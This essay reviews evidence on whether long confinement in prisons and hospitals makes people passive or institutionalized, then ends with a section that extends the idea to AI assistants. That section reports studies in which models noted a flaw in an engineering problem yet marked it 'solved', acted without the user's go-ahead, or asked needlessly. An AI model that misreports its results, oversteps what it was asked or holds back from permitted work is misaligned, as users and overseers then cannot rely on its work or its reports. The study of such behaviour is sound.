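Banister checked whether parole could have distorted the results. The 36 men paroled between the two tests had an average IQ of 113, against 108 for similar men whom the Parole Board had considered and kept in. This difference was not statistically significant. If it was real, though, selective parole should have made long-serving prisoners look less intelligent than newcomers even if nobody had declined. They did not look less intelligent, so selective parole is unlikely to have hidden a decline.

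The 18 refusals are more worrying. A man who has lost interest in everything has little reason to spend an hour and a half on puzzles for a visiting psychologist, so the men who refused could include the very cases Barton would have wanted to see. If all 18 had lost ten IQ points, including them would cut the prisoners' average gain from 4.8 points to a little over 3, which is still slightly more than the men outside gained. The study therefore can't have missed a general fall in intelligence because of the refusals, but it could have missed a serious decline in about one man in ten.

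Refusing to take part was not clearly a sign of apathy, though. About 30% of the men said no when prison staff first invited them, but hardly any of that group refused when the researchers asked them in person. Those who first refused may have objected more to the staff than to the tests.

Just over a fifth of the men originally selected were never tested. They could not or would not take part, some because they were in hospital. The team replaced them with others, so it would have missed any illness that prison had caused in those men.

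A larger problem is that the tests only required the men to respond. The psychologist came to the prison, set out the blocks, explained the task and started the clock. Wing and Freudenberg's patients worked only when nurses encouraged them, and a prisoner who had not started anything on his own for years might likewise do well on an intelligence test when prompted. The Durham results are good evidence that several more years in prison did not make these men less intelligent, but they are almost no evidence about initiative.

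The tests also provide little evidence about the first months of a sentence, because most of the men had already served years when the team first tested them. Group 1 did not differ significantly from the men outside on any test, which makes a large early loss of ability unlikely. But the groups were so small that the study could have missed a real difference of several IQ points.

### Canadian prisoners from the start of their sentences

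In *Coping, Behavior, and Adaptation in Prison Inmates*, Zamble and Porporino (1988) report interviewing 133 men in Ontario penitentiaries soon after they arrived, asking about their problems and habits before the charge and in prison. They interviewed the men again over the following year or so. The longitudinal results cover 122 men.

Many of the men were severely distressed at first, but for most this eased. Zamble and Porporino found little general or lasting emotional disturbance, though some men were still doing badly well into their sentences. The men's behavior hardly improved. They had mostly coped badly with problems outside and continued to do so in prison. Zamble and Porporino compared prison to a deep freeze, which keeps a man's habits much as they were until he gets out.

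If distress is worst on arrival, a study that begins testing prisoners in their first few weeks will tend to find improvement, whatever prison does to them later. A new prisoner may have just lost his job, his home and his girlfriend, and he may be coming off drugs. His mood will probably be better a year later, but it could still be worse than it was before his arrest. Zamble and Porporino asked prisoners about life before prison, which helps with this comparison, although the men had to answer from memory.

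In *Behavior and Adaptation in Long-Term Prison Inmates*, Zamble (1992) followed 25 long-term prisoners, all men, for more than seven years. This is among the few studies to track the same people from the start of their sentences for close to the length of time that worried Barton and Clemmer. The men did not become steadily more distressed. Over the years, they took more part in work and other structured activities and spent less time casually socializing with other prisoners.

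Clemmer would not have expected the second change, because men who were absorbing the prisoners' culture should have been spending more time with other prisoners. By his standards, these men were becoming less prisonized. Barton's view is harder to guess. More work is the opposite of enforced idleness, but going to a workshop when an officer unlocks the door takes little initiative, and losing touch with friends was one of Barton's eight causes. A man who avoids the yard would also give much the same answers about his socializing whether he had a correspondence course to finish or no longer cared for company.

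With only 25 men, the average change had to be at least about 0.4 standard deviations to reach significance, and the study would miss a true change of that size about half the time. Zamble's results are therefore evidence against a large, general decline in mood or activity, but the study could have missed a moderate decline, or a severe one in two or three men.

Averages may also hide different reactions. *Influence of Locus of Control and Custody Level* reports on 325 male prisoners who answered questions about depression on arrival and again later. Men who strongly believed that they controlled what happened to them were the least depressed both times. Only men who strongly believed that luck or other people controlled it became significantly more depressed after a period in prison. This seems to fit a mixture of the deprivation and importation explanations, since the men got worse inside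 but the change depended on an outlook they brought with them.

### Bonta and Gendreau's review

In 1990, James Bonta and Paul Gendreau reviewed this kind of evidence in *Reexamining the Cruel and Unusual Punishment of Prison Life*. They covered crowding, health, long sentences, solitary confinement, short detention and death row, and excluded studies that relied on prisoners' accounts without objective measures. They concluded that the research did not support the common belief that prison inevitably damages people. They found that some conditions harmed some prisoners, but they found no general deterioration. They thought researchers should study which people suffer under which conditions.

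The conclusion about long sentences relies heavily on the Durham and Ontario studies and is a fair summary of them. In those studies, intelligence did not fall, distress eased, and hostility went down in the same men over time.

Julian Roberts and Michael Jackson disputed the review in the same journal the following year. The psychologist Craig Haney has developed at length a more basic objection, that successful adaptation can itself be the damage. A prisoner who lets the prison decide everything will feel better because he no longer fights it and, like the hypothetical Carl in his eleventh year, will look well adjusted on most measures. The harm appears only after release, when nobody tells him what to do next. If Haney is right, a researcher who stops measuring at release will miss the most important effect, and a low distress score halfway through a long sentence could be a bad sign.

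One of the studies that Bonta and Gendreau included gives this objection some support. Roger Sapsford compared 60 men serving life sentences in England, some newly arrived, some in mid-sentence and some who had served an average of 14 years. The longest-serving men were less anxious and depressed than the newcomers, but more dependent and withdrawn. Because the study compared different men at one time, selection could explain these differences, so it cannot show that prison made the men dependent. It does show that one group of prisoners can be less distressed than another yet more dependent, so tests that find little distress do not rule out dependence.

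If this objection counts good adjustment in prison as hidden damage and bad adjustment as visible damage, no result obtained inside could count against the theory. The theory needs a checkable prediction, such as that men who adapted most completely to prison do worse after release than equally troubled men who never settled in.

### Three months in an Amsterdam remand prison

Researchers have more recently tested self-control, which may matter more than intelligence for life after release. Meijers, Harte and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Self-Control after 3 Months of Imprisonment*, tested 130 men during their first week in a remand prison, where most were awaiting trial. Three months later, the researchers could retest only 37. The men estimated that they spent six and a half hours of the daytime in bed, which suggests they had little to do.

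The men took six computerized tests, which gave eight main scores. Three of the scores changed significantly. In the table, r is the effect size, with values around 0.3 considered medium and values around 0.5 considered large.

| Test | First week | After three months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of available points bet in a gambling game | 0.51 | 0.61 | More risk taken (r = 0.49) |
| Variation in reaction time (milliseconds) | 72 | 85 | Less steady attention (r = 0.33) |
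| Planning problems solved in the fewest moves | 7.8 | 8.9 | Better (r = 0.34) |
| Time needed to stop a response (milliseconds) | 191 | 171 | No significant change |
| Impatience in the gambling game | 0.29 | 0.24 | No significant change |
| Errors in a memory search | 16.2 | 13.8 | No significant change |

Meijers and colleagues argue that practice probably explains the improvement in planning but cannot explain the other two changes, because practice should make people better. This argument is fairly convincing for attention but less so for gambling, where betting more is not clearly a worse performance. The men guessed which color of box hid a token and bet points on the answer. When nine boxes out of ten are red, a large bet on red is a good idea. Someone who already knows the game may bet more freely without having lost any self-control. The scores for impatience and for stopping a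 response both moved slightly toward better control, although neither change was significant.

Boredom could also explain the unsteady attention. A man pressing the same two buttons a hundred times, for the second time in three months, may let his mind wander because he has stopped trying. Prison might have caused that change in motivation, but it is different from losing the ability to concentrate.

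The study had no comparison group outside prison, as Meijers and colleagues acknowledge. It also lost 72% of its participants, mostly because they had been released. More than half of Dutch remand prisoners leave within a month. The men who stayed were more often violent offenders, but otherwise resembled the rest in their first-week scores. Similar scores at the start do not show that the others, especially those who went home, would have changed in the same way.

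### Teenagers in a New York jail

Rebecca Umbach, Adrian Raine and Noelle Leonard published a larger study in 2018, of 197 boys aged 16 to 18 in a New York jail. The boys looked at faces with different expressions and had to respond to some but not others. After about four months, they did worse at controlling their responses and recognizing emotions. *Mindfulness training improves attentional task performance in incarcerated youth*, a related earlier paper, found a similar decline in attention over four months, which was smaller among boys whose dormitories had received a course of mindfulness and cognitive behavioral therapy.

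The dormitories that got the course were chosen at random, so the second result is decent evidence that the course helped. The evidence that jail caused the decline is weaker, because the boys were not jailed at random and neither study tested boys who stayed at home. The decline is still striking, since teenagers normally get better at such tests with age and practice. But during those months the boys were also living through a trial, broken sleep and the threat of violence from other boys, which might make any teenager do badly on a computer test.

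These findings can't be extrapolated to decades in prison. If the Amsterdam men had kept raising their bets at the same rate, they would have been staking everything they had in just over a year, so the change must eventually slow down or reverse. The Canadian men's distress did ease after the first months. The Durham men had been inside for years and showed no general slowing, although they weren't tested on a gambling game or on how steady their reaction times were. A short-term effect might be the beginning of lasting damage or a reaction to a frightening few months. Only retesting the same people years later could distinguish the two, which is difficult in jails because almost everyone leaves.

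Even a brief loss of self-control could do harm if it lasted until release, and Meijers and colleagues suggest that it might make reoffending more likely. This would matter for a man released after 100 days even if he would have recovered by the third year of a longer sentence. But taking bigger risks differs from the listlessness that Barton and Wing described in long-stay patients, who would probably not have bet at all.

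### Similar men in different prisons

To find out why prisoners change, researchers need to compare similar people in different conditions. The best example comes from a California experiment designed to test a new system for scoring prisoners and assigning them to one of four security levels, which Berk (2004) describes in *Conducting a Randomized Field Experiment for the California Department of Corrections*. Over six months from November 1998, the state used the old system to place about half of more than 19,000 new prisoners and the new system to place the rest, depending on whether a man's identification number was odd or even.

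The two systems mostly agreed, but Scott Camp and Gerald Gaes (2005), in *Criminogenic Effects of the Prison Environment on Inmate Behavior*, picked out 561 men whom the old system rated Level I, the lowest, and the new one rated Level III. Because of their numbers, 297 went to Level I prisons and 264 to Level III prisons, where security was tighter and the other prisoners had worse records.

Whether a number is odd or even has nothing to do with a man's temper, age, childhood or criminal record, so the two groups should have been alike on average in all of these, and in traits that nobody measured. Gruninger's worry that courts send the most hostile men to the harshest prisons does not apply here.

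Over two years, the men in the two kinds of prison were about equally likely to break the rules. Sutton, who reviewed the study, puts the rate at about 62%, close to that of other Level III prisoners. Berk's figures, which may count misconduct slightly differently, show a record of it for only 34% of all the men whom the old system sent to Level I. So the men in the experiment seem to have behaved like high-risk prisoners even when they lived among low-risk ones. This strongly supports the importation explanation, at least for rule-breaking. But with groups of this size, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so the prison may still have had a modest effect.

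Closer supervision in Level III might also have hidden the influence of tougher company. Berk estimated that in Level IV, the highest level, the odds of misconduct were a tenth or less of those for men with comparable scores in Level I. That estimate relied on statistical adjustment rather than random assignment. But some high-security prisons keep men one to a cell and let them into the yard only in small groups, which would prevent many fights without changing anyone's character.

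The experiment compared two kinds of prison, so it could not show what these men would have been like without prison. If both kinds had made the men equally passive, the comparison would not have detected it. The experiment also lasted only two years and counted only rule violations, which reveal little about passivity.

### The same men after release

Gaes and Camp later followed the men after release, and this time the two groups differed. In *Unintended Consequences* (2009), they reported that men sent to Level III returned to prison at a rate 31% higher than those sent to Level I. The men had been assigned to the levels by chance, so differences in their records are unlikely to explain the result.

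This is the best evidence for the objection by Bonta and Gendreau's critics to measuring people only while they are in prison. Where these men were sent made little apparent difference to their disciplinary records over two years, and a difference appeared only after they left.

In *Do Harsher Prison Conditions Reduce Recidivism?*, Chen and Shapiro (2007) reached a compatible result for federal prisoners. They found that harsher conditions did not reduce crime after release and may have increased it, but their estimates were imprecise. The federal system also turns a score into a security level, so prisoners just above a cut-off go to stricter prisons than those just below it, although the two groups are almost the same on paper. Comparing these two groups comes close to comparing prisoners assigned by chance.

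It is less clear why stricter prisons would have this effect. A man in Level III spends his sentence among more experienced criminals, and he may come out with their contacts and their view of the world. *Bad Boys*, a paper on criminal identity, cites work by Amy Lerman that also used cut-offs in prison assignment and found that imprisonment can strengthen a person's identification with criminals. That would be prisonization much as Clemmer described it. Alternatively, a stricter regime may leave a man less used to making decisions, which is closer to Barton's concern. Parole officers might also watch men from high-security prisons more closely and send them back for things they would overlook in others.

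The readmission figures cannot separate these possibilities because they count every return to prison the same way, whatever the reason. One man might go back because he met more skilled burglars in Level III, and another because he could not keep track of his rent, appointments and parole conditions after years in which staff had kept track of everything for him.

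## Interviews with long-term prisoners and people released

People who have gone back to prison can explain in interviews what went wrong, which readmission figures don't show. Interviews also cover experiences that most of the tests missed, such as losing interest in the future or dreading release. But interviewees may misremember, or may want to seem stronger or more damaged than they are.

### Men who feared deterioration

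In the late 1960s the sociologists Stanley Cohen and Laurie Taylor taught a class on the maximum-security wing of Durham Prison. Their book *Psychological Survival* (1972) grew out of conversations with the men there, who faced very long sentences and talked constantly about time, lost friends and the fear of deteriorating. The men watched themselves for signs of decline and planned their days to prevent it, partly through study and exercise.

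Cohen and Taylor were dismissive of psychological tests. *Swimming with the Tide* (Crewe, Hulley and Wright, 2017) quotes their dry remark that the men never mentioned shifts in introversion or changes in reaction time. That is a fair criticism of the kind of testing Banister's team did. But prisoners can fear deterioration without deteriorating, and someone who studies every day because he dreads becoming apathetic has plenty of initiative. The most apathetic men on the wing were probably also the least likely to join a class. Cohen and Taylor's book is therefore good evidence that long-term prisoners expected harm and worked to prevent it, but much weaker evidence that the harm occurred.

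Later researchers asked prisoners to rate this fear against other problems. A questionnaire from 1978 listed 20 problems, including worry about "becoming a vegetable". *Re-examining the Problems of Long-Term Imprisonment* (Hulley, Crewe and Wright, 2015) compares the results from three small groups of long-term prisoners, 89 men in all, in Britain and the United States. Missing somebody ranked in the top three in each group, and fear of going mad ranked near the bottom. Becoming a vegetable was not in the top five or bottom five in any group. Two of the earlier researchers suspected that men played down their worries to seem to be coping. Hulley and colleagues left the question out of their own, much larger survey because its language was outdated, so that survey lacks the item closest to what Cohen and Taylor's men feared.

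In his 1978 study of life-sentence prisoners, Roger Sapsford looked for apathy, dependence and narrowed interests, which are close to the features Barton described. The longest-serving men were more dependent, which fits Barton's account. They were also withdrawn, which is some evidence of narrowed interests, though a man can avoid company and still follow the news closely.

Sapsford's work gives less support to the idea that prisoners become generally apathetic. In a 1983 book that Hulley and colleagues quote, he concluded from following men over time that they "did not deteriorate", because they came to terms with prison and used it for their own purposes. Thoroughly apathetic men would not have had such purposes. Most of the men regained some control over their lives in prison, and a few came to treat it as an inconvenience. If Sapsford was right that the men became dependent but not apathetic,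 dependence can develop without apathy, although Barton listed submissiveness and apathy as parts of one disorder.

### Haney's normal adaptations

Haney describes institutionalization as a set of normal responses to the extraordinary demands of prison life. He argues that adapting to prison can itself be harmful, which explains how someone with no mental illness could become institutionalized.

One way prisoners adapt is by relying on the prison for structure. A prisoner gains nothing by planning his day, so he gradually stops doing it and is out of practice when he leaves.

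Prisoners become guarded because trusting the wrong person can get them robbed or beaten. They tell people little and watch everyone. After release, a man may still refuse to sit with his back to a door or to tell his wife what is bothering him.

Prisoners also learn to control their emotions, since showing fear or grief may attract people who want to exploit them. They hide their feelings at first, and after some years they may hardly notice them. *'Sedative Coping', Contextual Maturity and Institutionalization Among Prisoners Serving Life Sentences* (Crewe, 2024), a follow-up of British life-sentence prisoners, calls this "sedative coping". According to Russell Webster's summary, *"Sedative coping" in life sentence prisoners*, suppressing emotion helps people get through decades in prison but creates difficulties on release.

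Haney thinks people internalize habits such as passivity and distrust so deeply that many of these habits continue after the surroundings change. If these habits are only sensible responses to prison, they should fade once they stop being useful. Zamble and Porporino's comparison of prison to a deep freeze also implies that a man comes out much as he went in.

The first months after release are a poor test of Haney's theory. A man on parole may live in a hostel with other former prisoners, under an officer who can send him back to prison, so guardedness may still be useful to him. The theory would be much more convincing if people were still guarded after five years in a safe home and had not been like that before prison. Interviewers can establish fairly well whether people are still guarded, but they have to rely on memory or on relatives to learn what those people were like before prison.

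### Post-incarceration syndrome

Some writers go further than Haney and argue that long imprisonment produces a distinct mental disorder. According to GBH's *Why people leave prison more broken than when they entered* (2023), the addiction specialist Terence Gorski coined the term "post-incarceration syndrome" in 2001 for a mixture of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), institutionalization, antisocial traits, social and sensory deprivation, and substance use.

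Liem and Kunst (2013), in *Is there a recognizable post-incarceration syndrome among released “lifers”?*, set out to check whether such a syndrome exists. They held long interviews about the lives of 25 people released from life sentences, who had served an average of 19 years. Besides symptoms of PTSD, which can follow a terrifying event and include intrusive memories and constant alertness, they found three further groups of problems:

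- institutionalized personality traits, such as distrust, trouble with relationships and difficulty making decisions
- social and sensory disorientation, such as getting lost or finding ordinary conversation hard
- alienation, a sense of not belonging among other people or in the present time

Liem and Kunst concluded that the syndrome is a discrete subtype of PTSD that results from long-term imprisonment. Their interviews are good evidence that some released people have these problems, and the trouble making decisions is close to what Barton and Haney would expect. But the conclusion about a subtype goes well beyond the evidence, because they had no comparison group.

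People serving life have usually killed someone, and many had violent childhoods. Either could cause symptoms of PTSD even without imprisonment. Some of the other problems could come from being away for 19 years, since someone who had spent that long in a very different country might also feel lost in a supermarket and out of step with old friends. To find out what prison adds, researchers would need to interview people with similar histories who had served short sentences or none.

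A syndrome also requires symptoms that tend to occur together. In a group of 25, two unrelated symptoms will show a correlation of 0.4 or more, in either direction, about one time in 20. A study of this size could easily find a cluster that would not appear in the next 25 people. Liem's later book, *After Life Imprisonment*, describes the same cluster among released lifers, but many of them were also dealing with parole conditions, and a person who can be sent back to prison for a mistake has good reason to hesitate over decisions.

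Distrust is especially hard to classify. *Neither mad nor bad?*, a paper on antisocial personality disorder, points out that prisoners often have little choice about becoming suspicious, aggressive and comfortable with deceit, traits that overlap with symptoms of the disorder. A psychiatrist could mistake these habits for a lifelong personality disorder, or could equally blame prison for traits that someone already had at fifteen.

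Prisoners and reform groups now commonly use the name, but GBH reports that the American Psychiatric Association does not recognize the syndrome. The problems may still be real, but nobody knows how common they are. Massachusetts prisons released about 1,700 people with criminal convictions in 2022, and no agency asked how many had symptoms.

### Life sentences from a young age

Ben Crewe, Susie Hulley and Serena Wright carried out a much larger study of people in England and Wales who had received life sentences at 25 or younger and had to serve at least 15 years before they could be considered for release. The survey covered 294 men, who rated how often they had each of 39 problems and how hard it was to deal with. Multiplying the two ratings gave a severity score from 0 to 25.

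Hulley and colleagues grouped the men by how much of their minimum term they had served. These are the average scores for some types of problem:

| Type of problem | First sixth (58 men) | Second sixth (100) | Middle third (86) | Last third (27) | Minimum term over (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, such as losing one's best years | 16.0 | 14.9 | 12.3 | 11.4 | 8.0 |
| Deprivations, such as missing people and comforts | 14.2 | 12.7 | 11.7 | 11.1 | 7.9 |
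| Rules and lack of control | 11.2 | 10.8 | 9.3 | 9.8 | 6.9 |
| Worries about release | 7.2 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| Mental well-being | 6.2 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

The first three types of problem were clearly less severe among men further into their sentences, while the last two showed no significant trend. Earlier researchers had taken similar results to mean that prisoners learn to cope and that the harm does not build up. Hulley and colleagues suggest that coping changes people. A man may miss his family less because he has become colder and more detached. One prisoner said that friends who visited him had told him he was "just existing". Hulley and colleagues do not claim that such men become dependent on the prison, which is what "institutionalized" usually means.

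The scores cannot distinguish a man who has learned to manage a problem from one who no longer cares about it, because both would report that it is easy to deal with. They also do not show that anyone changed. The researchers questioned each man once, and nearly all of the significant differences involved the 20 men who had passed their minimum term. Those men had shorter terms than the newcomers, and far fewer of them denied their guilt (30%, compared with 87% in the first sixth).

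The scores for missing somebody hardly differ between the second sixth and the last third of the minimum term (17.2 and 17.1), then drop to 10.2 among the 20 men who have passed it. If men gradually hardened, the score should have fallen more steadily. Perhaps some of the 20 had outlived their parents, or men with families waiting for them had been more likely to be released.

Crewe and colleagues' interviews with 125 men and 21 women give a more hopeful picture. They found that people in their first four years mostly lived a day at a time and thought only officers had control. A man two years into a 25-year minimum term said that nobody had control without a set of keys. Many felt overwhelmed if they tried to imagine the whole sentence.

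People further into their sentences more often talked about what they could control, such as their health, education, temper and plans. Bernard, who had served 24 years, organized his life around the gym, bulking up in winter and slimming down in summer. Others found purpose in religion or wanted to help younger people avoid their mistakes. Crewe and colleagues describe prisoners moving from fighting the tide to swimming with it, as they regain agency within limits they cannot change.

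If Crewe and colleagues are right, people can gain initiative during a long sentence, which is the opposite of what Barton would have predicted. But the average age was 22 among prisoners early in their sentences, 30 among those midway through and 46 among those late in their sentences. Many people become calmer and plan further ahead between 22 and 30 wherever they live. Jarman, in *Life imprisonment in mature adulthood*, found that men sentenced later in life were less motivated to imagine and work toward change. This makes it more likely that some of the growth Crewe and colleagues describe comes from growing up.

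The survey also offers only modest support for the idea of regained control. Scores for "feeling that you have no control over your life" fell from 12.2 among the newest prisoners to 8.3 among those past their minimum term, but the differences between groups were not significant. The control prisoners described was mostly over things the prison allowed. Planning a year of weight training, for example, takes initiative but gives little practice for tasks after release, such as finding a flat.

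### Coming to terms or giving up

Some of the remarks that Crewe and colleagues interpreted as acceptance would have worried Wing. For example, Zubair, three years into a minimum term of 29, said that prison was home now and that he had got used to it. Crewe and colleagues thought he was facing the fact that he would live there for decades, but Wing might have seen a growing indifference to life outside.

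Some interview researchers use the criminologist Ian O'Donnell's distinction between accepting prison and capitulating to it. Prisoners who accept prison stop fighting what they cannot change but still refuse inwardly to regard it as acceptable, while those who capitulate give up that refusal too. The distinction makes sense, but it depends on private thoughts, which interviewers can learn about only from what prisoners tell them.

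Joseph, who had served 22 years, kept repeating "It is what it is". The phrase could mean acceptance or surrender, but he explained that he no longer wasted energy on things he could never change and used it on things he could, which sounds much more like acceptance. He may have been describing his life accurately, or he may have wanted to give a sympathetic researcher a story with some purpose in it.

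Watching prisoners' behavior without asking about it can be misleading. *A Measure of Hope?* (Edgar, Vince and O'Brien, 2025) reports on a Prison Reform Trust consultation with 123 long-term prisoners. One man always closed his cell door before an officer could, so that he controlled when it shut. Another never closed his because he refused to do the officers' job for them. Both were holding on to some independence, though an observer might have called the first man submissive and the second passive.

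In the clearest cases, detailed questions can show whether a prisoner has come to terms with his sentence or given up. Suppose two men both say they have come to terms with theirs, and an interviewer asks what each has recently started without anyone suggesting it. One has applied for the same course three times, despite two refusals, and writes to his daughter every week although she seldom replies. The other can't think of anything and doesn't seem to mind. The first man has plainly not given up, especially if the education office and his daughter confirm his account.

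The second man is harder to judge. His prison may reserve its courses for people near release, and he may have nobody to write to. The best test would be to offer him a real opportunity, such as a job he once wanted. If he takes it, he had probably been adapting to a place that offered him little. If he refuses, he may have lost interest or may distrust the offer, and the interviewer would have to ask why. So an interview works best together with a change in the person's circumstances.

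Edgar and colleagues ask whether swimming with the tide might be evidence of institutionalization, but do not settle the question. One of their groups suggested that prisoners can resist institutionalization only if they recognize that they are institutionalized. On that view, a man is institutionalized whether he says so or denies it, because his denial only shows that he has failed to notice. Tan's interpretation of the patients who denied that there were too many rules had the same flaw.

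### Older patients in secure hospitals

Walker and colleagues heard similar accounts from older patients in forensic hospitals. One patient, who had spent 15 years in his current section, called himself institutionalized and thought it was wrong to get that way. Another liked having meals provided and no bills to pay, and said leaving scared him because he might forget to turn off the cooker. Staff described people who still thought of themselves as controlled and monitored after moving into the community.

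The interviewers asked broadly about quality of life, health and progress, so they did not prompt patients to talk about institutionalization. But 22 of the 37 patients had schizophrenia or a related disorder, and all were at least 55. The man who worried about the cooker might have lost the habit of cooking, his memory might have been getting worse, or he might have been right about the risk. His doctors would learn more from a few weeks of practice in a supervised kitchen than from another interview.

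Other patients in the same hospitals showed clear interest and pride in what they did. One man had become the workshop's expert in bookbinding, and staff and patients brought him books to repair. His account shows that a person can keep some initiative in a highly controlled place if he has something worth doing there, though it doesn't refute the other accounts.

Staff and patients may also describe the same reluctance to leave differently. For *A qualitative exploration of service users’ and staff members’ perspectives*, De Ruysscher, Vandevelde and colleagues (2020) interviewed ten patients and ten staff on a Belgian psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist spoke of a "hospitalization syndrome" in people who had lived there for years and could no longer imagine having their own room or making coffee when they liked. Patients spoke of safety, regular meals and a nurse at night.

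More than half the ward's patients were homeless, so they had good reason to value a bed. Staff had also told some long-stay patients that they could live there for the rest of their lives. A patient who believed this and stopped planning to leave may have been acting on what the hospital told him. But one former inpatient remembered wondering how she would cook at home again, so the psychiatrist's worry had some basis.

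### Memory, missing people and borrowed words

Prisoners who describe how they changed have to remember what they were like years earlier. Crewe and colleagues compared older prisoners' memories of their first years with what new prisoners said, and found the two very consistent. This supports the general picture, but long-term prisoners learn ways of coping from one another, and they may also learn the same story about how people change over a sentence. A man who now feels calm and purposeful could also easily exaggerate how lost he was at 20.

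The people missing from these studies may matter more. By the time of the research, 191 people who met Crewe and colleagues' criteria, nearly a fifth of everyone who qualified, had moved to secure psychiatric hospitals at some point in their sentences. The researchers acknowledge that their article describes how people who cope manage to do so and cannot show how everyone responds to such a sentence. Very withdrawn people who stayed in prison could also have declined to be interviewed.

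Studies of people after release have similar gaps. The Sentencing Project's *Reentry after long term imprisonment* (2026) is based on interviews with 33 people in the United States who had served 20 to 43 years. Of these, 45% rated themselves as "thriving" and another 33% as "surviving". This is decent evidence that decades in prison don't leave everyone helpless. It is weaker evidence of how many people do well, because people who are homeless or back in prison are harder to find, and nobody in the group had been home for more than three and a half years.

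Interviewees also use words they learned from other people. In *Beliefs about mental health in incarcerated males*, a prisoner says that he and his friends tease men who have become "prisonized", telling them, "Now you are damaged like the rest of us." The joke suggests that the men had noticed real changes in each other. Newcomers also learn from it what to expect and what to call it, so they may blame prison for ordinary forgetfulness or a bad month.

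Researchers and reformers can influence how people describe the effects of confinement. Edgar and colleagues assumed that institutionalization was a particular concern for long-term prisoners, and their survey asked about the main ways that long sentences harm people. Given this framing, it is unsurprising that all their groups agreed institutionalization was harmful. In Medical Xpress (2024), a practitioner who runs a 12-week program calls for teaching people about post-incarceration syndrome before they go home. That might well help people who are struggling, but it would make later interviews harder to interpret, because more people would describe their troubles in the terms they had learned.

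The details people give are usually better evidence than the label "institutionalisation". One prisoner in the British consultation compared himself to a "reel-to-reel tape player in an age of digital downloads", and another had not handled money during his whole sentence. *"Place-finding" as the key to reintegration after release from prison*, a study of older people leaving prison, calls the first stage "institutionalisation", but one participant says that it is hard to know everything because it is all different now. These people are describing missing knowledge and practice, and someone who lacks both may still badly want to learn how to use a phone.

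## What an over-narrowed AI assistant identity might look like

Nobody has shown that an AI system can become institutionalized. The idea of an *over-narrowed assistant identity* is a hypothesis, by analogy with the findings on patients and prisoners, that a language model might keep an ability but stop using it unprompted because its trained role doesn't include it. The hypothesis concerns only the model's behavior, not whether it experiences anything.

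A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing, and can then continue a passage in the voice of almost any character. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant with a set manner and limits, mostly by training it on examples of good replies and rewarding the replies that people or automatic graders prefer. The *assistant persona* is the character the model then presents by default. Much of that character seems to come from the text the model first learned from. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) took two models that had not been post-trained and pushed their internal state toward the assistant persona. The models then wrote more often as therapists, consultants and similar helpers.

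The comparison with a hospital is loose. Unlike a patient before admission, a model before post-training had no earlier job or habits of initiative to lose. A released model also doesn't ordinarily change as people use it, so any narrowing would come from its training rather than from a year of answering questions about parking permits.

### Five possible signs

Each sign below has a counterpart in the research on people, and each resembles something a good assistant ought to do.

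| Sign in a model | Finding in people | Proper restraint that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Notices a problem but does not raise it | Some men in Wing and Freudenberg's workshop could work, but did little unless a nurse encouraged them | Mentions a second bug but leaves the repair to the user |
| Asks permission for trivial choices | Sapsford's longest-serving prisoners were more dependent than newcomers | Asks before deleting a file permanently |
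| Gives a stock reply where a case needs judgment | Patients who left London's hospitals gained skills and routines, but their symptoms stayed the same | Gives everyone in danger the same emergency number |
| Keeps to its familiar role when offered a wider one | Wing's longer-stay patients had worse attitudes to discharge | Declines powers that the user has no right to grant |
| Learns what graders reward and aims for that | Clemmer's prisoners learned the customs of the prison | Follows rules that its developer intended |

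The example of the second bug comes from *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior that the AI company Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Askell and colleagues want a model that is fixing one bug to point out others it notices, but not necessarily to fix them. A model that lists three other bugs and fixes none of them has done what they ask.

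A model that mentions no other bugs is harder to judge. It may not have found them, which would reflect a lack of ability rather than an effect of its role. The simplest check is to ask it whether the code contains other bugs. It may also have been told not to mention them. Askell and colleagues give the example of an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't take its remarks as a forecast of delays. If that assistant didn't mention a storm, it would be following a reasonable instruction. A model shows the first sign only if it doesn't mention a bug even though it can find it, has no instruction to ignore it and would help the user by mentioning it.

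### Stating a flaw but reporting "solved"

The closest evidence for the first sign comes from engineering. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was sound, and the other had a single changed fact that made the situation physically impossible. For example, a gauge showed that the end of a beam had moved down, although the other figures meant it must have lifted. The models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the instructions did not warn that a problem might be flawed.

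Three recent Anthropic models failed to reject the flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies. Eleven of those 12 replies stated the flaw and answered a corrected version of the problem, but still reported the original as solved. This only partly matches the silence that the hypothesis predicts, because an engineer who read the whole reply would see the warning, though a program that read only the final status would miss it.

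Yang and Wang later retested four models, replacing "cannot solve" on the form with "flawed" and asking the model to name and explain the defect. Claude Opus 5 went from rejecting 12 of the 30 flawed problems to rejecting all 30, and the older Opus 4.8 went from 9 to 30. This may be comparable to the effect of encouragement in the workshop.

But the new form may have prompted the models to look for flaws as well as report them. In most of its earlier failures, Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw at all, so permission to report it cannot be the whole explanation. With the new form, three of the four models also solved fewer of the sound problems. Some failures were plain mistakes that encouragement to speak up would not fix. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, often made the check that should have revealed the flaw and then drew the wrong conclusion from it.

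### Asking too much and too little

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested when models check with the user before acting. Ten models judged proposed actions in 156 short scenarios, such as moving a meeting or deleting a file, and Pochampally compared their choices with the majority view of three computer science students. The models held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where the students would have gone ahead, and went ahead in 20% to 59% of the cases where the students would have held back. Nine of the ten acted too readily at a higher rate than they held back needlessly, the opposite of what a general loss of initiative would produce.

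One result fits the hypothesis better. Some scenarios came in pairs that differed only in whether the user had asked for the action. In one pair, the user asks the agent either to move a meeting to 3 PM or only to check the calendar for conflicts and report back. When the user hadn't asked for the action, the models took it 78 to 100 percentage points less often, while the students' support for it fell only from 81% to 53%. The models treated the request as a strict limit, while the students thought it depended on the case. However, there were only three students, and many users would prefer an agent that leaves their calendar alone.

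Every model stopped to ask less often when it carried out tasks with simulated tools than when it judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate was 47.5% when judging and 4.2% when carrying out tasks. A questionnaire can therefore make a model look much more hesitant than it is when it carries out tasks. The two settings differed in several ways, so it is unclear which difference caused the drop.

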